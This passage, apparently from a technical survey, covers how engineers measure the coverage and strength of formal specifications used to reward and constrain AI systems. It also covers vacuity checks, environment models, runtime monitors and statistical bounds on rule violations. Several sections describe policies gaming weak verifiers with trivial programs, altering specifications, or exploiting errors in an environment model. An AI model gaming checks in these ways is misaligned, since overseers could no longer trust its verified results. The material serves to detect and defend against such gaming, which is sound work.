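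Starting early is important because the rule relies on many accepted errors being in groups where few outputs pass. In runs with the lighter penalty, errors spread until over 80% of them were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more errors than groups chosen at random.

These experiments covered 40 training steps in two environments, and Li and colleagues assumed that the strong check was reliable. If the strong check has gaps, the policy can learn to produce errors that pass both checks, and the argument by Moya and colleagues then applies to the combined record. When the reward already comes from a program verifier, the strong check must add information that the specification lacks. Running a second prover on the same specification can catch bugs in the first, and an integrity check like the one Ma and colleagues used can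 confirm that the model didn't change the specification. But to find programs that exploit a weak specification, engineers need a stronger specification, tests written from the original request, or a person who reads the program.

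## Measuring what the specifications cover

Before engineers can strengthen a specification, they have to find out what it leaves open. They usually call this its coverage, a term used for three separate questions: whether every hazard and requirement has a specification, how tightly each specification limits behaviour, and how many of the inputs that occur in practice meet its preconditions.

### Requirements, strength and inputs

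Engineers check the requirements by listing everything the system must do or avoid, using the original request, known hazards and past incidents. Next to each entry they write the formula that covers it, and an entry without a formula is a gap. The typical failure is a hazard that nobody formalised. For example, the office rule forbids sending a message before approval but does not cover recipients, so an assistant that sends an approved message to the wrong customer satisfies it.

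The list cannot be compiled only function by function, because some requirements concern several functions together. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the core functions of 108 open-source libraries into verification tasks for the proof assistant Lean and includes such requirements. One library stores settings at different levels of precedence. If a user sets the same key at a low level and then at a higher one, a later lookup must return the higher-level value. A specification of only the storing function or only the lookup function cannot express this requirement.

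Counting functions without postconditions doesn't measure the gaps in a program's specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) examined 794 Dafny programs in which 1,403 of 2,747 methods, functions and similar constructs had no postcondition. Helper functions often have none, but the specification of the method that calls them may still constrain what they do.

Engineers check a specification's strength by looking for two programs that satisfy it but return different outputs for the same input. A specification that fails this check is typically missing a clause, such as the third postcondition of `Find` or the clauses that the models in *Re:Form* dropped during training.

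Engineers check the inputs by recording real ones and running the precondition on each as an ordinary test. Suppose a verified search method requires a sorted list, and 800 of 10,000 recorded calls pass an unsorted one. The proof covers 92% of the calls and guarantees nothing about the rest. Dafny checks that verified callers satisfy the precondition, so this failure typically occurs where unverified code, such as a web server, calls the verified method.

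The recorded inputs have to come from actual use. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) generated inputs for thousands of Dafny methods. The median share that met the precondition was 11.8% when values were drawn at random and 100% when they were built to fit it. Both figures describe the generator, so an auditor can't use them to judge how often real callers meet the precondition.

Engineers also have to consider strength and input coverage together. If `Find` is specified without its third postcondition but with an added precondition that the array is empty, the only permitted position is zero. The specification then limits behaviour as tightly as possible, allowing exactly one output for each input it admits, but it covers almost none of the inputs anyone would search.

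### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible specifications

Silva and colleagues define strength by counting permitted outputs. A specification $S = (P, Q)$ consists of a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$. Let $X_P$ be the set of inputs that satisfy $P$, and let

$$A_S(x) = \{\,y \mid Q(x,y)\,\}$$

be the set of outputs that the specification permits for input $x$. The output includes any changes the method makes to stored data. There are four cases:

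| Specification | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $X_P$ is not empty, and $A_S(x)$ has exactly one member for every $x$ in $X_P$ | `Find` with all three postconditions |
| Weak | $A_S(x)$ has more than one member for some $x$ in $X_P$ | `Find` without the third postcondition |
| Vacuous | $X_P$ is empty | `Find` for arrays of negative length |
| Infeasible | $A_S(x)$ is empty for some $x$ in $X_P$ | The task that asks for a square number between $x$ and $y$ |

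For the array [4, 7, 7] and the value 7, the full specification of `Find` permits only position 1, counting from zero. Without the third postcondition, the specification also permits position 2 and the array's length, 3.

A specification can be both weak and infeasible. The task about square numbers has no answer for some inputs but nine answers for $x = 0$ and $y = 100$. No program verifies against an infeasible specification. A vacuous specification rewards whatever the model writes, because every program satisfies it.

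### Two certificates that anyone can recheck

Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, produces a certificate for each label, a Dafny file that anyone can recheck without trusting whoever wrote it.

To certify that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program around the method, called a harness. The harness calls the method twice with equal inputs and has to guarantee that the two outputs are equal. When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the specification of the called method and ignores the code inside. The proof can therefore rely on nothing about the two outputs except that both satisfy $Q$. If Dafny still proves them equal, then for every admissible input

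$$Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2) \Rightarrow y_1 = y_2,$$

so the specification permits at most one output. It also permits at least one, because Dafny has verified the original method, and that method's own output satisfies $Q$.

A vacuous specification would also pass this test, since a statement about all admissible inputs is true if no inputs are admissible. The checking program therefore adds `assert false` to the end of the harness. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other and the program rejects the certificate. Dafny may miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues still have to assume that the preconditions of the certified methods can be met.

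Some harnesses need proof hints. For example, one method in the dataset adds each number in a list to the next. Its specification fixes the length and every element of the result, but Dafny does not automatically prove that two lists with equal elements are equal. The certificate can state this step explicitly, but it may not assume it.

DafnyCert certifies that a specification is weak by supplying a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs differ. For example, one method takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and computes the smallest number of rungs to add. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0, but the benchmark it came from had labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with a line that sets the result to 0, and Dafny verified this program against the same specification.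 For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

A separate validator checks that each certificate leaves the original method and its specification unchanged, that the added code contains no unproved assumptions, and that both calls receive the same input. It then runs Dafny on the file. The trusted base, which must be correct for a certificate to hold, is the validator, Dafny and the assumption about preconditions. A weakness certificate also depends on Dafny's compiler, because someone has to run the two programs.

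The tool certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically. Silva and colleagues completed four of the remaining 340 certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to a language-model agent, which could revise each certificate until the validator accepted it. The validator checks exactly the property that the label describes, which avoids the risk of letting a model retry against a weak specification. A fault in the validator or in Dafny could still allow a wrong certificate to be accepted.

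### Weak specifications in two benchmarks

The 3,910 methods come from two benchmarks of verified Dafny programs. VeriEquivBench contains programming puzzles that a language model translated into Dafny. Dafny-Synthesis contains short programming tasks with specifications that human annotators had assessed.

| Benchmark | Methods | Certified strong | Certified weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
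| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

In VeriEquivBench, 85% of the methods have weak specifications, but this is not an estimate for verified software in general. VeriEquivBench asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per puzzle, so many are weak by design. In Dafny-Synthesis, the share is 23%. Both benchmarks consist of small, self-contained methods, but earlier studies have also found faulty specifications in verified distributed systems.

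The labels are more worrying than the overall share. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so Silva and colleagues compared labels only for files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong in these files, they certified 252, or 70.2%, as weak. An engineer who used these labels to choose training tasks would train mostly on specifications that accept more than one behaviour.

The labels are poor because they record how the language model produced a specification rather than an assessment of its strength. The model first translated the puzzle directly into a specification, which was labelled "strong" even if no program had been verified against it. It then wrote a verified program, whose specification was labelled "weak". Silva and colleagues certified 88 of the "weak" specifications as strong. They inspected ten of these, and all ten matched the puzzle. In five of the ten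 cases, the specification labelled "strong" for the same puzzle had no postcondition.

Human annotators made fewer mistakes, but they too mostly overrated the specifications. The certificates contradict the human labels for 20 of the 218 methods in Dafny-Synthesis, and in 19 of these the annotators had called a weak specification strong.

However, the two kinds of label measure slightly different things. The benchmarks' labels are meant to record whether a specification captures the task as described, while a certificate records only whether the permitted output is unique. If a task allows several answers, a specification that captures it perfectly is still weak by the certificate's criterion, so some of the 252 labels may be defensible. The twentieth disagreement in Dafny-Synthesis shows the opposite problem. The annotators called the specification weak, and it permits exactly one behaviour,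 but not the one the task describes.

### Mutation scores

DafnyCert finds its second programs through mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and checks whether anything detects them. Programmers normally use this method to judge a set of tests, but Amaral and colleagues use it to judge specifications. Their tool changes the code but not the specification, then runs the verifier on the changed program, called a mutant.

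MutDafny has 40 operators, or kinds of change. Thirty come from tools for other programming languages and include replacing `<` with `<=`, replacing a comparison with `true` or `false`, and deleting a statement. Amaral and colleagues derived the other ten from likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects. These include swapping two neighbouring statements and replacing a variable with another of the same type.

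If the verifier rejects a mutant, the mutant counts as killed. If the verifier accepts it, the mutant survives. The mutation score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{killed} + \text{survived}},$$

which leaves out mutants that are not valid programs and those on which the verifier runs out of time. Suppose the tool produces 20 mutants of a method. Two are invalid, one times out, the verifier rejects 14 and accepts three. The score is 14/17, or 82%.

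MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants from all 794 programs. Of these, 76,517 were killed and 30,459 survived, for a combined score of 71.5%. The average score per program was higher, at 82%, so programs with many mutants tended to score lower.

A surviving mutant may be harmless. If the loop in `Find` runs while `i < a.Length`, a mutant might run it while `i != a.Length`. Since `i` starts at zero and increases by one each iteration, both loops stop at the same point. The mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no specification should reject it.

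Such equivalent mutants are common. Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 survivors from 24 programs, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 revealed weaknesses in just five specifications, and the researchers could not decide about the other 50. One of the weak specifications was for a method that returns the elements common to two arrays. It required every returned element to be in both arrays but did not require every common element to be returned, so a mutant that always returned an empty list survived. After the researchers strengthened the five specifications, the verifier rejected all 77 mutants.

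A high score can also be misleading, because the verifier may reject a mutant for reasons unrelated to the postconditions. Suppose `Find` loses its third postcondition but keeps the loop invariant that no element before `i` equals $x$. One operator replaces the test `a[i] == x` with `false`, so the program always returns the array's length. The remaining postconditions permit this wrong program, but Dafny rejects it because the loop invariant no longer holds, and the mutant counts as killed. Another mutant returns the array's length when it finds $x$. It keeps the invariant true, so it survives and exposes the weak specification. The score therefore depends on which changes the tool tries.

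Silva and colleagues had certificates for every method, so they could measure how often the score was misleading. Among the 324 methods for which the tool had computed a score but found no certificate, 61 of 72 strong specifications scored below 100%, mostly because of equivalent mutants, and 21 weak specifications scored exactly 100%. This selection favours difficult cases, but in these cases an engineer would have had only the score to rely on.

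Silva and colleagues added a simple mutation operator that replaces the whole body of a method with default outputs, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, this operator alone exposed 68.7%, while producing only 0.6% as many mutants as the full set of operators. Engineers can run this check on every specification before training begins. The check is especially relevant to rewards because a trivial program is one of the easiest exploits for a policy to find.

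Other tools examine the proof instead of changing the program. ProofPulse classifies a specification as strong if the proof of the postcondition uses every line of the code. In the comparison by Silva and colleagues, 393 of the 805 specifications it classified as strong were weak. A proof can use every line of one program even though the specification also permits a different program.

### Vacuity and coverage in temporal logic

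Temporal formulas can hold for the wrong reason. Consider the requirement that every complaint eventually gets an answer:

$$G(\mathit{complaint} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{answer}),$$

where $G$ means "at every step". If no complaint ever occurs in the environment model, the formula is true of any assistant, including one that cannot answer complaints. The formula then holds vacuously. Most model checkers give a counterexample when a formula fails but nothing comparable when it holds, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out, so the engineer sees only a yes.

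Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for formulas that hold and would still hold if made stricter. For the complaint rule, the engineer replaces $F\,\mathit{answer}$ with "false", which gives the stricter formula $G\,\neg\mathit{complaint}$, or "no complaint ever occurs". If the model checker confirms the stricter formula, the original result was vacuous. If the stricter formula fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a complaint. Since the system satisfies the original formula, that run also contains an answer, and the engineer can read it to see how the system follows the rule.

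The same test applies to the weak form of the office rule. Replacing *approve* with "false" turns the rule into "no message ever goes out". If the new rule also holds, the assistant satisfies the original only because it never sends anything.

Vacuity is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a mistake. Purandare and Somenzi note that it often points to a problem in the system model, its environment or the formula. It can also be intended. For example, if designers have made it impossible for a queue to overflow, a rule requiring an alarm on overflow holds vacuously. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe in *Vacuity in practice* that users do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require a lot of computation, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest.

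Some formulas are vacuous in every system, and engineers can detect this before they have a system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that a formula is vacuous in this way exactly when simplifying part of it leaves its meaning unchanged. In $(\neg\mathit{send}\ U\ \mathit{approve}) \wedge F\,\mathit{approve}$, the second half adds nothing, because the strong "until" already requires an approval. Whoever wrote the formula may have intended a different second condition.

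Coverage tests in model checking change the system to find out which parts of its behaviour the specification constrains, whereas vacuity tests change the formula. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi ask how complete a specification is once the system has satisfied it. In the traditional test, described in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, the engineer flips the value of one signal in one state and checks the specification again. If the specification now fails, it covers that value. If it still holds, the system could have behaved differently there without violating it.

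Suppose a small model of the office assistant passes through three states, *waiting*, *approved* and *sending*. It has two output signals, one for sending a message and one for writing a log entry, and both are on only in the last state. The table compares the weak form of the office rule with a set of three rules, which adds that a message must eventually go out and that every message must have a log entry in the same step:

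| Flipped value | Office rule alone | All three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Message in *waiting* | fails | fails |
| Message in *approved* | holds | fails |
| Message in *sending* | holds | fails |
| Log entry in *waiting* | holds | holds |
| Log entry in *approved* | holds | holds |
| Log entry in *sending* | holds | fails |

The office rule covers one of the six values, and the three rules together cover four. The other two concern log entries for messages that do not exist. The office needs another rule if it relies on the log, but it can leave the gap if extra entries are harmless.

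Even with full coverage, this test cannot reveal that the rules ignore misdirected messages, because the small model has no signal for the recipient. Mutation testing has the same limitation, because it can change only what the program already contains. To find a missing hazard, engineers need a list of requirements compiled from sources outside the model.

### Rules that should permit many behaviours

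A unique output is arguably the wrong standard for safety rules, which are meant to leave many behaviours open. The office rule allows any wording and any delay after approval. If strength means permitting only one behaviour, the rule is weak, and strengthening it would mean prescribing every message word for word. Silva and colleagues also assume that methods are deterministic. A language model that samples its answers can produce different messages from the same input, so their definition does not apply to it directly.

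For a safety rule, the question is whether any permitted behaviour is unacceptable. If $B(x)$ is the set of acceptable outputs for input $x$, a safety rule needs

$$A_S(x) \subseteq B(x),$$

whereas a strong specification has exactly one member in $A_S(x)$. Neither condition implies the other. A good safety rule can permit thousands of outputs, all of them acceptable. The specification in Dafny-Synthesis that fixed the wrong behaviour permits one output per input, and for some inputs that output is not acceptable.

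Nobody can compute $B(x)$ in most applications, since a formal description of it would be the specification the engineers want. Weakness certificates are still useful, because each one gives a person a concrete difference to judge. Nobody would accept 0 as an answer to the ladder problem when the right answer is 462, but a method that returns the last position of $x$ instead of the first may be acceptable. Because some differences are acceptable, the number of weak specifications is not a count of defects.

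Engineers could also require uniqueness only for the outputs that matter. For example, two versions of a program that controls an agent's tool calls may word their log messages differently, but they should allow exactly the same calls. A harness could test for this by comparing only their decisions to allow or block each call.

A permissive rule is more dangerous as the only source of reward than as a constraint, so the office reward also included the task of sending a message. The task specification should usually be much tighter than the safety rule.

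### Formalising the same requirement twice

Tests for strength and vacuity start from the formal specification, so they cannot reveal that its author misread the requirement. One possible remedy is to have two people or models formalise the same text separately and compare the results. Maji (2026) tested this with language models in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using 96 descriptions of who may take part in a clinical trial.

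One model, the Specifier, extracted numerical conditions, such as a minimum age, from a text and combined them into a Dafny predicate. A second model, the Implementer, read the same text and wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. It had access to the names and types of the Specifier's variables but not the thresholds. Dafny then checked whether the method and the predicate agree for every possible patient.

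The separation is essential. In an earlier version, both models worked from the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents verified at the first attempt. That result showed only that the models could encode the list consistently, since neither had to interpret the text. With separate readings, agreement was much lower:

| Specifier and Implementer | Agreement | One reading missed conditions | Contradiction |
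|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini for both | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages leave out documents for which a model failed to produce a usable formalisation. The averages barely changed over three runs, but the classifications of individual documents were less stable. Even with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, only 71.9% of documents received the same classification in all three runs.

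Agreement also fell as the number of conditions rose. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, it was 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions, 52.8% for four to seven, and 15.4% for eight or more. The last group has only 13 documents, but agreement should decline with more conditions because a single difference breaks it.

The comparison catches mistakes. For one document, one model required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. For another, the models disagreed about whether 18-year-olds qualify, which a human reviewer could easily overlook. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, a reviewer would have to read 37 of 91 documents to settle the differences. Not every difference is a misreading, because Maji instructed the Specifier to read literally and the Implementer to infer the clinical intent. The newest pair of models may have contradicted each other so often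 partly because they followed these instructions more closely, but the experiment cannot establish that.

Agreement between two formalisations is much weaker evidence. Maji had no reference answers, so 59.3% agreement does not mean that 59.3% of the formalisations were correct. Two models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, especially if they are copies of the same model. In one case, the two formalisations agreed on conditions that no patient could meet. In another, the Implementer called the Specifier's predicate instead of writing its own conditions, and Dafny accepted the method. Removing this case lowers agreement for that pair from 14.3% to 13.2%.

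The set-up also hides some omissions. The method's inputs come from the Specifier's list of variables, so if only the Implementer identifies a condition on blood pressure, it has no variable for expressing that condition. A Specifier that misses conditions therefore makes agreement easier to reach. This may partly explain why agreement stayed at 53.0% with the weaker model as Specifier but fell to 14.3% with the weaker model as Implementer. Checking the two lists of conditions against each other would reveal such omissions.

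Giving an example on which two formalisations differ is more useful than only reporting that they differ. Suppose two engineers formalise the office rule, one with the strong "until" and the other with the weak one. A model checker can search for a run that satisfies only one of the formulas, and would find the one in which the reviewer never replies and the assistant sends nothing. The office manager can decide whether that run is acceptable without reading any temporal logic, and that decision determines which formula to keep.

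## Checking the environment model against the deployed system

A proof that the assistant satisfies the formula the office manager chose covers only the reviewer and the mail server as the environment model describes them. Engineers therefore try to model everything the real reviewer and server can do, and they compare the model with what happens once the assistant is in use.

### Models that allow more than reality

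An environment model over-approximates the real environment if every possible real run is also a run of the model. A rule that holds on all the model's runs therefore holds on all real runs.

The model only has to let the reviewer approve, refuse or stay silent at every step, so the engineer does not need to know how she makes decisions or how often she answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests the same approach for human behaviour in general. Its model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one, and the verifier has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set.

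Proofs that something good eventually happens are harder to carry over to the deployed system. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that every request for approval eventually gets a reply. This is false in a model where the reviewer may stay silent at every step, so the engineer adds the assumption that a reviewer who keeps being asked eventually replies. The proof now succeeds, but if the real reviewer has left the company, she never replies. The model permits her silence at each step, and only the infinite run as a whole breaks the assumption, so no finite log can reveal the problem. A log can reveal a message sent too early, because that happens at a definite step.

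Claims about what is possible can also fail. The model may show that the assistant can get a message out, because the modelled reviewer can approve one, while the real reviewer rejects every message.

Seshia and colleagues warn that over-approximating the environment of a car in rush-hour traffic would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. They also warn that engineers may not even be able to list all the variables that matter. In the office, a model in which any program can write to the approval field covers every real program, but no assistant that relies on the field can pass. The engineer has to narrow the model, for example by assuming that only the review system writes to the field. Somebody then needs to check that each such assumption holds in the real office.

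### Faults at the edge of verified systems

Assumptions of this kind have failed in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and tested the systems with disturbed network traffic and file operations, and they found 16 bugs:

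| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and operating system | 11 | A server crashes because it expects every request to arrive in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts incorrect programs when it runs with incompatible libraries |
| Specification | 2 | The specification does not require the system to execute a repeated request only once |

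None of the bugs were in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification seems to have worked well on the parts it covered.

A bug in Chapar shows how a proved guarantee can fail when the model leaves out a real behaviour. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In a test, one client stored a value and then replaced it. A second client read the new value and stored a reply to it. The network then delivered the packet with the old value again, and the server applied it a second time. A third client saw the reply together with the old value, an inconsistency that Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out.

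The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testers can focus on a small area. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three systems are a small sample, and the study did not cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. But *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and most of its bugs were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

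A proof can also be about a stand-in for the code that people will run, like the Nagini models of Python projects in SWE-Proof. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues therefore required the agent to submit both the Nagini program with its proof and a patch to the repository. The project's own tests, which the agent never saw, graded the patch. The reward gave partial credit for each failing test the patch fixed, similar to the graded score for proofs.

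With the proof specialist in the loop, training raised the best rate of full verification from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the best rate of patches that passed the tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. The two best rates may come from different passes over the held-out tasks, so the gap between 88.1% and 72.5% does not measure how often a verified program accompanied a faulty patch. An auditor would need that number, which requires counting both results for each task.

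In a run without the specialist, the full verification rate rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the rate of passing patches went from 62.4% to 68.8% with no statistically clear trend. Better proofs about the Nagini program are therefore weak evidence of better patches. The tests are also an incomplete check, but they run the code that the project would use.

### Computing how often a trained policy breaks a rule

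Many trained policies break a rule only occasionally, and the engineer wants to know how often. To find out, the engineer combines the policy with a Markov decision process, as Gross and colleagues did for language models playing games. With the policy choosing the actions, the process becomes a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next state.

Suppose the office assistant asks for approval and the request sometimes times out. After a time-out, the trained policy usually asks again, but occasionally it sends the message anyway:

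| State | Next state | Probability | Determined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | 0.6 | reviewer |
| waiting | refused | 0.1 | reviewer |
| waiting | timed out | 0.3 | reviewer |
| timed out | waiting | 0.98 | policy |
| timed out | violated | 0.02 | policy |

The assistant sends the message after an approval and drops it after a refusal, so both of those states are safe. Let $v$ be the probability of an eventual violation from *waiting* and $w$ the probability from *timed out*. Then

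$$v = 0.3\,w, \qquad w = 0.98\,v + 0.02,$$

which gives $v = 0.006/0.706 \approx 0.0085$. The assistant breaks the rule for about one message in 118. A model checker such as Storm solves the same kind of equations for much larger chains.

The result depends on the reviewer as much as on the policy. If requests time out half the time and the reviewer approves only 40% of them, the violation probability rises to about 0.02 with the same policy. An engineer who knows only that the time-out rate is between 0.2 and 0.5 can use the model checker to compute the worst case over that range, which is again about 0.02. Seshia and colleagues point to convex Markov decision processes for this purpose. These models replace single transition probabilities with sets of possible ones.

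The policy's probabilities can be uncertain too. Gross and colleagues avoided this by fixing the random seed, so each state led to a single action. If the assistant samples its answers, the engineer has to estimate how often it sends a message after a time-out.

### How a small error per step grows

A model with slightly wrong probabilities can give a badly wrong answer over a long run. The usual measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $\epsilon$ of the real one.

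Now imagine running the model and the real environment side by side with the same policy and the same starting state. One can pair their random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. While they agree, the same argument applies to the next step. They therefore agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. An event can have different results in the two runs only if they separate, so for every event $A$

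$$|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{model}}(A)| \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^n \le n\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 200 steps, the bound is $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$. If the model checker computes a violation probability of 0.0001, the real probability could be as high as 0.18, about 1,800 times the verified value.

The real error is often much smaller than the bound, because many mistakes in a model are unrelated to the rule. If the reviewer answers a little faster than the model predicts, few messages may be affected. But the error can also come close to the bound. Suppose the model omits a faulty tool that marks the draft as approved with probability 0.001 at every step, and the assistant sends the draft when this happens. Over 200 steps, the assistant sends an unapproved message with probability 0.18.

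Making the probabilities accurate enough is rarely practical. To keep the possible error over 200 steps below 0.0001, each step's distribution must be accurate to within about 0.0000005. Even estimating a time-out rate near 0.3 to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about 800,000 recorded requests for a single state.

### Counting departures from the model

An over-approximating model avoids much of this difficulty because it has no probabilities to get wrong. It lists what can happen next, and the real environment departs from the model only when it does something not on the list. If the engineer has proved that the rule holds on every run of the model, the rule can fail only in a run with a departure, so the probability of a violation is at most the probability of a departure.

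A monitor can count departures by comparing each recorded step with the model. Suppose it observes 600,000 steps and finds none. If the chance of a departure per step is $p$ and steps are independent, a record this clean has probability $(1-p)^{600{,}000}$. This falls below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 5 in a million, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/600{,}000} \approx 0.000005 .$$

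For an episode of 200 steps, the probability of any departure is then at most about $200 \times 0.000005$, or 1 in 1,000. The engineer gets the same bound by treating the record as 3,000 episodes without a departure, which requires only that the episodes be independent, not the individual steps. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires six million steps without a departure.

The office could also reach the bound of 1 in 1,000 without a proof, by observing 3,000 episodes with no violation. But it would need a reliable way to recognise every violation, which may be difficult for a rule such as "never reveal a password". A record with no departures from the environment model supports every rule the engineer has proved in that model, including rules whose violation would leave no trace in the log. A monitor may also detect a departure before any harm occurs.

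The bound applies only if the recorded steps represent deployment. A log from March to May contains no summer holidays, when a substitute may handle approvals differently. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a car that drives a million miles without intervention. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars, and the safety estimate might then no longer hold. A million miles is also a small sample for estimating a low failure rate. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a run is three per million miles.

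When the monitor finds a departure from the model, the engineer can widen the model, repeat the proof and check the old log again. The log will now show no departures, but only because the engineer adapted the model to it, so a new confidence bound must be calculated from new data.

### When the labels are wrong

The monitor gets its events from the labelling function. If that function labels an automatic "I have received your request" as an approval, the proof and the monitor both keep using a label that no longer means what the specification intends.

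Suppose the assistant asks for approval of 50,000 drafts and the reviewer refuses 5,000 of them. If the labelling function misreads 1% of the refusals as approvals, the assistant sends 50 refused drafts. The monitor's log shows *approve* before *send* in each case, so it shows no violations.

A false *approve* is more dangerous than a missed one, because it lets the assistant send a message without approval, while a missed *approve* only makes the assistant wait. For *send*, a missed event is the dangerous error, because a message goes out without the monitor detecting it.

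*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey on the safety of predictive models used by agents, describes how errors in observations can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Yu concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe. In the office, a model could predict the next label almost perfectly even when that label is wrong.

Engineers have to check labels against a source independent of the labelling function. They can show the reviewer a random sample of drafts labelled *approve* and ask whether she approved them, and they can compare *send* events with the mail server's records. If all of 300 sampled approvals are genuine, the share of false ones is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound is far weaker than the one on departures, so for a busy office the labels may well be the largest remaining uncertainty.

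An engineer can also include labelling errors in the environment model by letting the label *approve* appear without a real approval. The verifier will then reject every assistant that relies on the label alone. To pass, the system needs another safeguard, such as a signed approval that the mail server checks itself.

### Monitors that act when the model fails

A monitor that detects a departure from the model can also intervene. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors for physical systems from the verified model and proves them correct. The safety proof about the model applies to any run in which the monitor's conditions hold. If they fail, the system switches to a safe fallback action.

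Their running example is a water tank whose level $x$ must stay between 0 and a maximum $m$. A controller measures the level and sets the flow $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The level never exceeds the maximum if the controller always chooses

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

because even at the highest permitted flow the tank is just full when the controller acts again. The negative limit is the rate at which the outlet can drain the tank.

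Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5 litres and the controller acts every second. The flow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.8, the monitor rejects the choice and the fallback can close the inlet. The controller may be an unverified neural network, since the monitor checks each choice before it takes effect.

The monitor also checks whether the water level is consistent with the model. With a flow of 0.4, the level should be 9.9 litres after one second. If the sensor reads 10.1, water is entering from somewhere else. The monitor detects this only after the tank has overflowed.

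The system needs a safety margin to act in time, and the size of the margin depends on how far reality can deviate from the model. If unexpected inflow never exceeds 0.1 litres per second, the controller can subtract 0.1 from the permitted flow. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are impossible without such a limit. In that case, their monitors still detect deviations when the sensor takes a reading, but they may miss what happens between readings, and the fallback can only reduce the damage.

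Later work extended the proof towards the machine code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated controller programs from verified models, so that the safety of the whole system depends only on whether the physical model is accurate. Verified monitors check this during operation. The researchers used three provers, verified one of them inside another to shrink the trusted base, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work made the method more robust and extended it to a wider range of models.

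Seshia and colleagues propose modelling the environment with assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally these assumptions are as weak as possible, but a slightly stronger one may be preferable if it is easier to monitor. For the office, "only the review system writes to the approval field" is a good candidate, because the database can record who made each change.

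The office can also safely fall back on holding back every message under the approval rule, but a car on a motorway cannot simply do nothing. In the design that Dalrymple and colleagues outline for autonomous cars, a backup system takes over when the monitored assumptions fail. It guarantees fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### Why optimised policies find the model's mistakes

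Training a policy on an environment model makes the model's errors more dangerous. The policy learns to choose actions that the model wrongly represents as safe and high-reward, and to avoid those it wrongly represents as harmful. The trained policy therefore tends to rely on errors that make actions look better than they are.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has learned its model mostly from trips along the main corridor. The robot then finds a rarely used shortcut, which the model predicts to be safe because the data contain no forklifts there. Forklifts do use the shortcut, and the robot can collide with one.

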